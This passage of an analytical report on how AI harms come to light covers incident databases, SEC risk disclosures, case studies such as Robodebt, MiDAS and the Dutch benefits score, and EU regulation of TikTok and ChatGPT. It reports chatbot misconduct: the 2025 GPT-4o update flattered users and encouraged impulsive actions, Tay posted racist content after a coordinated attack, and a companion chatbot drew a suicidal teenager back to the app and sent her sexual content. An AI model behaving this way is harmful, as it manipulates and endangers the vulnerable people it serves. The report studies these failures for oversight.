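| Agents and workflow software | 7 | 6% |
| Cybersecurity and malicious automation | 5 | 5% |
| Gambling and profiling | 3 | 3% |

The 8% for chatbots understates the share of records that involve conversational systems. People probably got most of the fake citations from chatbots or similar assistants, and adding that category would bring the share to 17%. At least two of the seven institutional cases also involved conversational systems. In one, a British police force relied on false intelligence from Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and in the other, an automated phone line in Washington state failed to serve callers in Spanish. Without those two, institutional decisions and profiling together make up at most eight records, or 7%. Recommender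 systems have no category.

*Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) provides the best available breakdown for January 2014 to October 2024, sorting 3,494 OECD records by the words they contain. Social media platforms made up 12.2% of the records, ChatGPT and other generative AI 10.7%, and facial recognition 10.4%. The distinctive words included "facial", "police" and "bias" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and "hallucination" and "jailbreak" afterwards.

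| Type of system | OECD records, 2014–2024 | New AIID records, February–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10.7% (ChatGPT and generative AI) | 8%, or about 17% with formal documents |
| Recommenders | Within the 12.2% for social media | No category |
| Decision systems | 10.4% for facial recognition, others not separate | At most 7%, including profiling |

The two columns don't show a trend, because they come from different databases with different categories. The categories also don't correspond neatly to types of system, since "social media" covers privacy and moderation as well as the ranking of posts. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found 174 AIID incidents up to March 2025 in which a large technology company had harmed its own users, and tied only four of them specifically to TikTok's "For You" recommendations.

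The results also depend on how the records are sorted. The largest topic in the OECD analysis, with 29.6% of the records, was a catch-all for algorithmic bias and general AI news, which could include many records about hiring tools and risk scores. A second method of sorting the same records put ChatGPT's share at 5.7%, about half the first figure. MIT's classifier agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* reports that the classifier still gets some incidents wrong.

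The shift in vocabulary is therefore more informative than any single percentage. Before 2022, much of the public record concerned systems that monitored or assessed people without conversing with them. Generative AI now makes up a much larger share of that record. Older systems may be getting less attention than before, or the same amount while the total has grown.

### Correcting for exposure and reporting

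A count of recorded incidents combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

Exposure is counted in uses, so the harm rate is the share of uses that cause harm. The reporting rate is the share of harms that pass all six filters, and only this rate is directly relevant to whether harms escape public notice. In the invented example below, a chatbot has 50 times as many recorded incidents as a credit score.

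| | Chatbot | Credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 200 | 4 |
| Exposure | 1 billion conversations | 10 million decisions |
| Recorded incidents per million uses | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Reporting rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Actual harms | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Actual harms per million uses | 20 | 4,000 |

Dividing by exposure reverses the ranking: the credit score's rate is twice the chatbot's. After also correcting for reporting, it is 200 times the chatbot's. Someone who looked only at the raw counts would send inspectors to the chatbot instead of the credit score.

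In practice, the reporting rate is hard to estimate. Four recorded incidents in 10 million decisions could mean that the score harmed four people and every case was reported, or that it harmed 40,000 and almost none were. Nobody can tell which from the database alone, because it contains only the reported cases. An auditor could estimate the total by checking a random sample of decisions. If 40 out of 10,000 were harmful, the total would be about 40,000, and the reporting rate would be about one in 10,000. But outsiders seldom have that kind of access to a lender's decisions.

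Even a very low reporting rate would not prove that everyone had neglected the system, because the rate measures only how often harms become public. The lender's own staff might find and correct most of the errors without disclosing them.

Mengesha and colleagues made a partial correction with real data. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when people in the US sought support. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published how often its models responded badly in such conversations. The researchers combined these figures with estimates of how many people used chatbots.

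| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The problem appears to have grown six- to tenfold based on the records, but by about two-thirds based on the estimates. The estimates also suggest that each conversation became much safer because newer models responded better. The OECD figures are particularly misleading, because only one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

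The estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, and because OpenAI measured bad responses on conversations it described as challenging, so the rates in ordinary conversations may have been lower. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for such uncertainty, they found a 59% chance that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew, and a 10% chance that both had risen. In the remaining cases the change was too small to classify.

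Even if the estimate of 4 million harmful responses is ten times too high, a dozen AIID records cover only a tiny fraction of them, though a few records describe many conversations at once. So a chat interface does not guarantee that harms become public. Most of these conversations are private, and many users would not want to share them.

The correction was possible only because OpenAI had published figures on its users. Mengesha and colleagues note that for most kinds of AI harm, nobody outside the companies knows how many people use a system or how many decisions it makes. They could not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Anyone who tried to estimate harm from credit scores would face the same obstacle, and the lack of usage figures is a reason to expect that such systems get less outside scrutiny.

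### Which AI risks companies disclose to investors

Companies with shares on US markets must describe their material risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether these filings had warned of the kinds of harm that the companies' AI systems later caused.

The researchers first assigned each of the 9,001 incidents to one of 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, privacy or false information. They then looked for the same types in 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Two language models did most of the labelling, and the main model's labels closely matched a human's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident, so there were four possible outcomes.

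| Was the type of risk in the company's filings? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

A mention in a filing is poor evidence that anyone examined the system. A very general warning was enough to put an incident in the first group. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as advance disclosure when its Bing chatbot made things up. After 88% of the incidents in this group, the company either left the relevant passage unchanged or revised it without adding anything about the risk. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

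The study's main illustration is a pair of incidents from November 2024 involving Google's parent company, Alphabet. In one, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had warned in its annual filing that January that its AI might produce "harmful content", so the incident counts as disclosed. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their income and press freedom. Alphabet mentioned no risk of that type in its filings before or afterwards.

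Allmendinger and colleagues classified incidents by type of harm, regardless of interface, so this is not a direct comparison of a chatbot with a system without a human-like interface, even though both came from the same company in the same month. Alphabet's warning would have matched an incident in which Google's search engine exposed people to violent content, but not one in which Gemini degraded the news on which a whole society relies.

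The study's most striking result also compares groups that mix different kinds of interface. Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false answers, unreliable performance and security flaws. They did so for only 2% (4 of 169) of "social system harms", which include disinformation, mass surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem and the concentration of power. System failures include chatbots' false answers, car crashes and warehouse robot failures, while social system harms include deepfake propaganda and changes to search rankings.

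Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a risk when someone can make them pay for the harm. A person injured in a crash can sue the carmaker, but a Turkish reader with fewer independent news sources has no obvious claim against Alphabet. The researchers could see only the filings, not the costs, so they can't rule out that some harms missing from the filings also cost companies money.

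The gap between 67% and 2% depends partly on how finely the study divides risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24 types, filings covered 42% of social system harms, up from 2%, while coverage of system failures stayed at 67%. Coverage rises because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then also counts as a warning about damage to the information ecosystem. If any mention of AI harm counted, filings would have covered 67% of social system harms and 80% of system failures. The direction of the difference is therefore more reliable than its size. The difference also held among the 13 companies with both kinds of incident, so it isn't simply a contrast between careful and careless companies.

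Some results are evidence against a simple link between interface and disclosure. Tesla had warned of the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, most of which involved driver-assistance software that people do not chat with. From 2016 to 2019, all 36 system failures that filings covered were Tesla's. By contrast, Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely failed to disclose the risk that people would rely too much on their chatbots.

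Whether a company supplied the AI system or only used it may matter more. Suppliers' filings had warned of the risk type in 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that only used a system. This could affect many systems without a human-like interface, because the organization that scores or screens people often buys the software. Richards and colleagues looked at AIID cases in which an AI system harmed people while they were doing something else, such as applying for a job. The developer was a separate company in 25% of these cases and unknown in 32%.

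Companies rarely responded publicly to incidents, whatever kind of AI system was involved. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the 163 AIID reports that editors had tagged as responses were not official responses from the developer or deployer. The official responses they describe concerned two chatbots (Microsoft's Tay and an earlier version of Gemini) and a security robot that ran into a toddler. In each case, the company would have found it hard to deny what had happened. This is consistent with visible failures being more likely to get a response, but we can't tell how much more likely from so few cases.

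The filings study covers only part of the AI industry. Three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the SEC, and five companies account for 76% of the incidents the researchers could match. OpenAI, which was privately held, is missing even though the databases link it to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The incidents come from news-based databases, so harms that never became news are absent from both sides of the comparison.

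Disclosure has improved quickly since ChatGPT's release. The share of incidents whose risk type appeared in no filing fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies seem to have responded more to general concern about AI than to their own failures, since only 6% of first warnings about a type of risk came within a year of a similar incident at the same company. For discrimination and toxic content that affected groups or society, the share missing from filings fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% afterwards. Those categories include harm from classifiers and ranking systems, so attention to chatbots may have led companies to disclose more about AI without a chat window too. However, 96% of social system harms were still missing from filings after the start of 2024.

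## How harms from systems without an interface came to light

A database entry records that a harm became public, but seldom how long it had lasted or who already knew about it. Investigators have established many of these details for four systems without a chat interface: Australia's Robodebt scheme, a Dutch risk score for childcare benefits, Michigan's unemployment-fraud software and a US health-risk algorithm. In the first three cases, someone warned of the harm well before the authorities ended it, so a lack of attention can't fully explain why it lasted.

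Robodebt and the Michigan system applied simple rules that programmers had written, and used no machine learning. The Dutch model included a self-learning algorithm, and the health algorithm was a statistical model that predicted costs.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview. Robodebt's software compared the income people had declared each fortnight with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, often as a single figure for the year. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period. It then raised a debt for any fortnight in which this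 average was too high for the benefit paid.

Averaging income produces errors when work is irregular. For example, someone might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and live on benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. Their A$13,000 in earnings averages A$500 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. The software would therefore treat the person as having earned an undeclared A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Australian law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so a debt calculated this way was unlawful as well as inaccurate.

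DHS had compared the same records for years before Robodebt, but had used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Officials examined about 20,000 files a year, contacted the people concerned and, if necessary, asked their employers for details. Under Robodebt, DHS sent 20,000 notifications a week, and people had to disprove the debts themselves. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

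The people who received these demands were in the best position to see the error, but DHS made it hard for them to act. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Some people had moved and never received a letter. When people did not respond, the software went ahead with averaging. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact, so DHS could have predicted that most debts would be based on averages. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had such debts, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

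The first warning came in November 2014, before the scheme began, when the Department of Social Services received advice that averaging did not accord with the law, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing that proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government.

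The public discovered the problem within about three months of DHS launching the full online system in September 2016. By December, news outlets and social media carried many stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Services, which represents community organizations, wrote to the minister that month and identified averaging as a cause.

DHS paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix practical problems, and the Ombudsman examined it. Officials gave the Ombudsman a false account of why they had set aside the 2014 legal advice. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules reflected the law, and DHS resumed the scheme. Ministers then cited the report against their critics, which made later scrutiny harder.

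Some overseers did recognize the fault. According to The Canberra Times, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in March 2017 that averaging was unlawful. The tribunal set aside other debts for similar reasons. DHS carried out the tribunal's order in each case but went on averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore.

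Two people took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, DHS recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings without a ruling on averaging. But it also sought advice from the government's Solicitor-General, who concluded in September that averages alone could not prove a debt. On 19 November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis.

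The delay greatly increased the number of people affected. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, so 81% came after the fault was public. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled other debts. It had expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The scheme instead cost more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

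### The Dutch childcare benefits score

The Dutch public learned that parents claiming childcare benefits had been treated unjustly before it learned that an algorithm was involved. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a "risk classification model" that the tax authorities adopted in 2013 to score applications for the benefits. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and non-citizens received higher risk scores. When the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and investigated them.

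The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. The model only chose whom to investigate, and harsh rules caused much of the harm afterwards. A parent who had forgotten a signature could face a demand to repay a large sum at once. The authorities also had to show that their fraud detection paid for itself, which gave them a reason to recover money even when an accusation was wrong.

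Officials who handled these cases could see the application and the score but not what had produced the score. Even an official who resisted automation bias therefore could not check whether the score was reasonable. Parents who asked which information was wrong or missing often got no answer.

The National Ombudsman had published a critical report by 2017. The Venice Commission (2021), a European body that advises on constitutional law, used it as one of the two sources for its account. Amnesty International says the authorities failed to act on warnings from parents, lawyers, journalists and whistle-blowers. The affair became a public scandal in 2018. The authorities' use of a self-learning algorithm did not emerge until 2019, according to the journalist Melissa Heikkila.

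The later discovery makes sense because parents could recognize an unfair demand from their own papers, while showing that the model gave non-citizens higher scores required knowing that it existed and getting information about how it worked. The Dutch case is good evidence that people can examine a decision closely without noticing the software behind it.

The Netherlands' highest administrative court had applied the repayment rules strictly for years. In 2019 it began to consider whether repayments were proportionate (Verfassungsblog, 2021). This ended the court's support for the harshest demands, but not the use of the risk score. The Dutch cabinet fell over the scandal in January 2021. In a press release, the Venice Commission (2021) concluded that the country's checks had eventually worked, though they had taken years.

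### Michigan's unemployment-fraud software

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used it from October 2013 to August 2015 without active human oversight. When MiDAS detected a possible problem with a claim, it sent the claimant questions. According to the union federation Michigan AFL-CIO, the questions went to online accounts, often six months or more after the claimant had gone back to work. If the claimant didn't reply, the software recorded a finding of fraud.

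The penalty was 400% of the overpayment, plus 12% interest, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 became a bill of $5,000 before interest. The federation says that most people learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refunds or part of their wages. The federation is not a neutral source, but Michigan Public (2016) reports that the state's Auditor General also found that many people had received no notice. As in Australia, a failure to respond counted against the people who were least likely to know they had been accused.

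A *Detroit Free Press* investigation, carried by Government Technology, found a major fault in how MiDAS imported data, which often left it without the information it needed to judge a case. Agency records showed that officials should have known about the problem more than a year before August 2015.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. The state first reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). That figure is too high to apply to every accusation. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers about 28,000 further cases. The agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year and confirmed the rest. If the same share held for all 28,000, about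 two-thirds of the accusations across both groups were wrong:

(20,965 + 0.475 × 28,000) ÷ (22,427 + 28,000) ≈ 68%

The agency could have noticed that something was wrong without examining the software. FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, describes a graph in a state audit that shows the backlog of appeals growing to more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. The Auditor General also found that only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld. The error rate among all the findings may have been lower than 92%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But with so few findings upheld, the agency should have checked a random sample of the people who had not appealed.

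People outside the agency also drew attention to the system's flaws. By April 2016, FOX 17 (2016) had been reporting on them for about a year, and some of the accused had begun a class action in 2015. The agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases on its own in August 2015, but this did not immediately undo the earlier decisions. In May 2016, Michigan Public reported that the state was still asking a woman for $4,000 after she had won her appeal against a fraud finding.

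### The health-risk algorithm

Unlike people affected by the other systems, those affected by the fourth had almost no chance of noticing the error. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that affected millions of US patients. Health systems used its risk scores to select patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them. At the same risk score, they were considerably sicker than white patients.

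For example, suppose two patients are equally ill. One sees specialists regularly and will cost $10,000 next year, while the other struggles to get appointments and will cost $6,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient as lower risk. An auditor who checked only whether the predictions matched the bills would find nothing wrong.

Correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A patient who missed out would not have received a rejection letter, and a doctor looking at one patient's score could not have seen a difference between groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing scores with signs of illness across many patients. This is the clearest of the four examples of missing attention, because the fault went unnoticed until someone looked for a pattern. Even wider coverage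 would not have been enough if reviewers had compared the scores only with costs.

### Chatbot failures that surfaced in hours or days

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for young adults, on Twitter in March 2016. Users launched what Microsoft called a coordinated attack, and Tay soon posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* reports that Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets before Microsoft suspended it, within 16 hours of its release. Nobody could have read them all at about 100 a minute, but every tweet was public, and one offensive tweet was enough to prove the fault. BBC's *Tay* reports that Microsoft apologized that week.

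The problem with OpenAI's overly flattering update to ChatGPT was less obvious, because many people enjoy flattery. On 24 April 2025 the company began to release a version of GPT-4o that praised users too readily, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem, and the launch process included no test for it. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' unease because the standard tests looked good and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

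User approval may have helped cause the fault as well as hide it. OpenAI trained the updated model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes can favour agreeable answers. Millions of people can therefore read a chatbot's output and still give misleading feedback if they like the fault.

After the launch, users complained widely about the flattery, according to VentureBeat (2025). By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In Australia, officials had also gone ahead despite a warning, but the government then kept using averaging for almost three years despite public complaints.

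### Deaths linked to companion chatbots

Some harmful conversations stay private for much longer. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, began using Character.AI, an app that offers chatbots with different personalities, in August 2023. CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* reports that she told one chatbot 55 times that she felt suicidal. She died by suicide on 8 November 2023. Her parents did not learn until 2025 that she had confided in a chatbot, and they sued the company on 16 September that year, 678 days after her death.

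The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) recounts that her parents occasionally checked the apps on her phone, kept devices in the hallway overnight, and had arranged for her to see a therapist. From a distance, her use of Character.AI looked like texting with friends. A police report released to the family six months after her death noted that the app had been open on her phone, but her mother did not recognize its significance.

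Juliana Peralta's family might never have looked at her chats without an earlier lawsuit. In October 2024, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III sued Character.AI over his death. Peralta's mother later approached a law firm, where a lawyer read Juliana's notebooks and noticed similarities to Setzer's notes. A technical consultant then helped the family recover about 300 pages of conversations from Juliana's phone.

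Some of the messages were plainly wrong even when read alone. CBS News reports that Juliana's mother found in the chat records that chatbots had sent her daughter sexually explicit content, but only long after Juliana's death. The failure to deal with Juliana's suicidal thoughts was less obvious, and is easier to see in the whole conversation than in one message. The chatbot she confided in responded with sympathy and encouraged her to keep her therapy appointment. Her parents complained that it also kept drawing her back to the app, never directed her to crisis help, and alerted nobody.

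The lawsuits don't establish that chatbots caused the deaths. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the suits. OpenAI faces similar claims, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company has denied that its products were responsible for the death of 16-year-old user Adam Raine. The point about detection holds whether or not chatbots caused the deaths, because a child repeatedly expressed suicidal thoughts to a chatbot and no adult in her life knew.

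Publicity prompted some response. One day after the Setzer lawsuit, and about two years after the app's launch, Character.AI announced a pop-up that directed users to a suicide-prevention line. It stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in late November 2025, according to K-12 Dive, although journalists soon found that users could easily lie about their age.

### Comparing the detection lags

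A detection lag lasts until someone who can stop the harm recognizes it. That date is often uncertain because officials may conceal what they knew. The table therefore uses the date the problem became public or, for ChatGPT, the date OpenAI recognized it. "End" means the date the operator stopped the practice or a court restricted it.

| Case | Start | First known warning | Recognition | End | Start to recognition | Recognition to end |
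|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Mid-2015; full launch September 2016 | November 2014 | December 2016 | November 2019 | 18 months; 3 from full launch | 35 months |
| Dutch benefits | 2013 | By 2017 | 2018 | 2019, when the court eased its approach | About 5 years | About 1 year |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | By August 2014, in agency records | About April 2015 | August 2015 | About 18 months | About 4 months |
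| Health-risk algorithm | Varied by health system | October 2019, in the study | October 2019 | No single date | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tay | March 2016 | Within hours | Within hours | Within 16 hours | Under 16 hours | Under 16 hours |
| ChatGPT update | 24 April 2025 | Before launch | 27 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 3 days | 2 days |
| Character.AI (Peralta) | August 2023 | October 2024, in the Setzer lawsuit | September 2025 | November 2025 | 25 months | 2 months |

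The two fastest discoveries both involved chatbots, but the Peralta case took longer to surface than Robodebt or MiDAS did. The lag from August 2023 is 14 months even if it is measured only to the Setzer lawsuit, when the danger to teenagers became widely known. Among the chatbots, harms seem to have surfaced sooner when many people could see and share the output. Tay posted in public, and ChatGPT's users could compare similar replies, while Juliana Peralta's conversations stayed on her phone.

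For Robodebt, the strict detection lag was arguably zero, because the February 2015 document requesting ministers' approval for further work contained advice that the idea would need a change in the law. About two-thirds of the time from the first trials to the scheme's end came after the press had exposed it. The weak factor in the formula for catching and correcting faults was the chance of response. More reviewers would have achieved little while DHS was willing to disregard their findings.

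The MiDAS records also suggest that the agency failed to act on information it already had about the faulty data. The Dutch authorities ignored warnings about how they treated parents, but for years few outsiders could examine the risk score itself. The health-risk algorithm best fits the theory that a lack of attention was the problem. No single explanation covers all four systems, even though none had a conversational interface.

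The responses may have differed largely because OpenAI had less to lose by stopping than the Australian government did. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of its model in about a day, and its users could switch to a competitor if it did nothing. The Australian government would have had to give up expected savings and face claims for refunds, and people on benefits could not take their claims to another government. A government that ran a welfare chatbot on the same averaging rule would have had the same reasons to resist.

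A fault can also come to light faster when it reaches more people, even if each person is no more critical. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the fault reached all of them and one in 100,000 complained effectively in public, there would be 5,000 such complaints a week. At the same rate, Robodebt's 20,000 weekly notifications would produce one every five weeks. Australians clearly complained more often than that, so the calculation only illustrates the effect of scale.

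The table can't establish an average difference between chatbots and other systems, because all seven cases became notorious. As with incident databases, harms that nobody has noticed are missing. A risk score that has wrongly penalized people unnoticed since 2015 would already have a lag of more than 11 years, and a teenager's private chats might never come to light. Leaving out such cases makes the typical lag look shorter than it is, probably for both kinds of system, and nobody knows which kind this affects more.

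## What laws and regulators examine

Laws can require people to check AI systems they would otherwise have no reason to check, and can give regulators the power to force corrections. EU lawmakers have placed their heaviest duties on feeds, hiring tools and credit scores, which have no chat interface. But some of those duties have not yet taken effect, and New York City has barely enforced its audit rule for hiring software. Narrower rules for chatbots have often taken effect sooner after the problems they address became known.

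### Recommender systems under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The threshold is based on exposure, not on whether a service has a conversational interface. The European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2023) lists the first 19 services that the Commission, the EU's executive body, placed under these rules on 25 April 2023. They included TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Google Search, and had four months to comply.

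The text of the Act published by the Council of the EU requires these companies to assess, at least once a year, how their services could harm society, for example by damaging mental health, elections or the rights of children. They must also do this before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Each assessment must consider how the design of the recommender system affects each risk, and the company must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds.

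Outsiders also check the company's work, using information about the feed that users don't have. An independent auditor must examine the company's compliance every year, with access to all relevant data, and give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or justify refusing them. The Commission can demand internal data and an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tested it. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also get data to study risks to society.

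Companies choose and pay their own auditors. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result and limits how long one firm can audit the same company, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

Platforms must also offer users a version of each recommender that is not based on profiling (using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour). In its guidelines, the EU's data protection board, EDPB (2025), adds that platforms should present the options equally and not nudge people towards the profiled one.

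If a platform hides or demotes a post because it considers the post illegal or against its rules, it generally has to tell the author why and disclose any use of automation. The author has at least six months to complain for free, and the platform can't leave the decision on the complaint to software alone. These rules only partly help people who don't know that a feed filters posts, as was true of many of the Facebook users in Eslami and colleagues' study. If a feed ranks a lawful post low because it predicts that few people will like it, the platform doesn't have to notify anyone.

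Even people with a financial interest in such ranking find it hard to police. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) point out that users and businesses often can't tell whether a platform made something prominent because it was relevant, because someone paid, or because the platform wanted to steer them. A second EU law, the Digital Markets Act, forbids the largest platforms to favour their own products in rankings. Franck and Peitz argue that it also constrains recommenders in several other ways, although it does not regulate the power to recommend itself. European law, at least as written, therefore gives feeds a good deal of attention.

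### The findings against TikTok

The European Commission began investigating TikTok in 2024 and issued three sets of preliminary findings against it in 2026. The first set, described in the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), came in February and concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender. The Commission found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless". The second set, in July, concerned the protection of minors.

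The third set, on 6 November, dealt with the recommender itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed shows more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The officials knew of no similar enforcement action elsewhere.

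The investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. A moderator reviewing each video separately would have found nothing to remove, because the alleged harm comes from seeing hundreds of them in a row. The investigators therefore analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and obtained internal documents. One official said they did not need the exact algorithm. This suggests that an overseer can find a fault in a faceless system's pattern of outputs without reading its code.

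In its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok acknowledged that repeated exposure to similar videos could harm people even when each video was permissible (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). But it gave one set of ratings to a whole category of "Online Engagement Risks", "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them, so a reader can't tell how dangerous it thought the recommender was.

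Some of the evidence for that improvement wasn't relevant. TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against rabbit holes, which it calls dispersion, spaces out similar videos that don't break the rules, and the removals don't show how many of those a user still sees in a row. Isola adds that TikTok measured its user tools by how many people adopted them, not by whether they worked. According to the Commission, the tools were mostly ineffective, since refreshing the feed helped only briefly and the "not interested" button stopped having an effect after a while.

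TikTok may have been able to measure the effect of its safeguards. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Martin, an internal TikTok review described a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing this group with other users is the standard way to test whether such changes work.

The DSA obliged TikTok to examine its recommender every year, which secured the coverage that the formula for catching and correcting faults requires, but not the vigilance, since TikTok's assessment failed to establish how often the feed produced harmful sequences. The response has also been slow. The Commission reached its preliminary findings on the "For You" feed more than three years after the duties began to apply to TikTok in late August 2023. TikTok can still contest the findings, and it will face a fine of up to 6% of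 its annual global revenue only if the Commission confirms them.

In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision.

### ChatGPT's late designation

The strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applied to feeds 40 months before they applied to ChatGPT, which suggests that regulators do not pay attention only to systems that converse. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* is dated 31 August 2026 and gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that no AI chatbot had been designated before.

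The delay came partly from ChatGPT's later launch and its legal classification, not only from a decision to examine feeds first. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, when the big feeds were long established, and the Commission could classify it only as a search engine, based on its web search function. By OpenAI's own count, that function averaged 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold, and 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025. ChatGPT had therefore clearly qualified for less than a year of the 40 months. By the time of the designation, it had 159.1 million users, more than three times the threshold (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). Still, for three years EU law required yearly audits of TikTok's recommender but not of ChatGPT.

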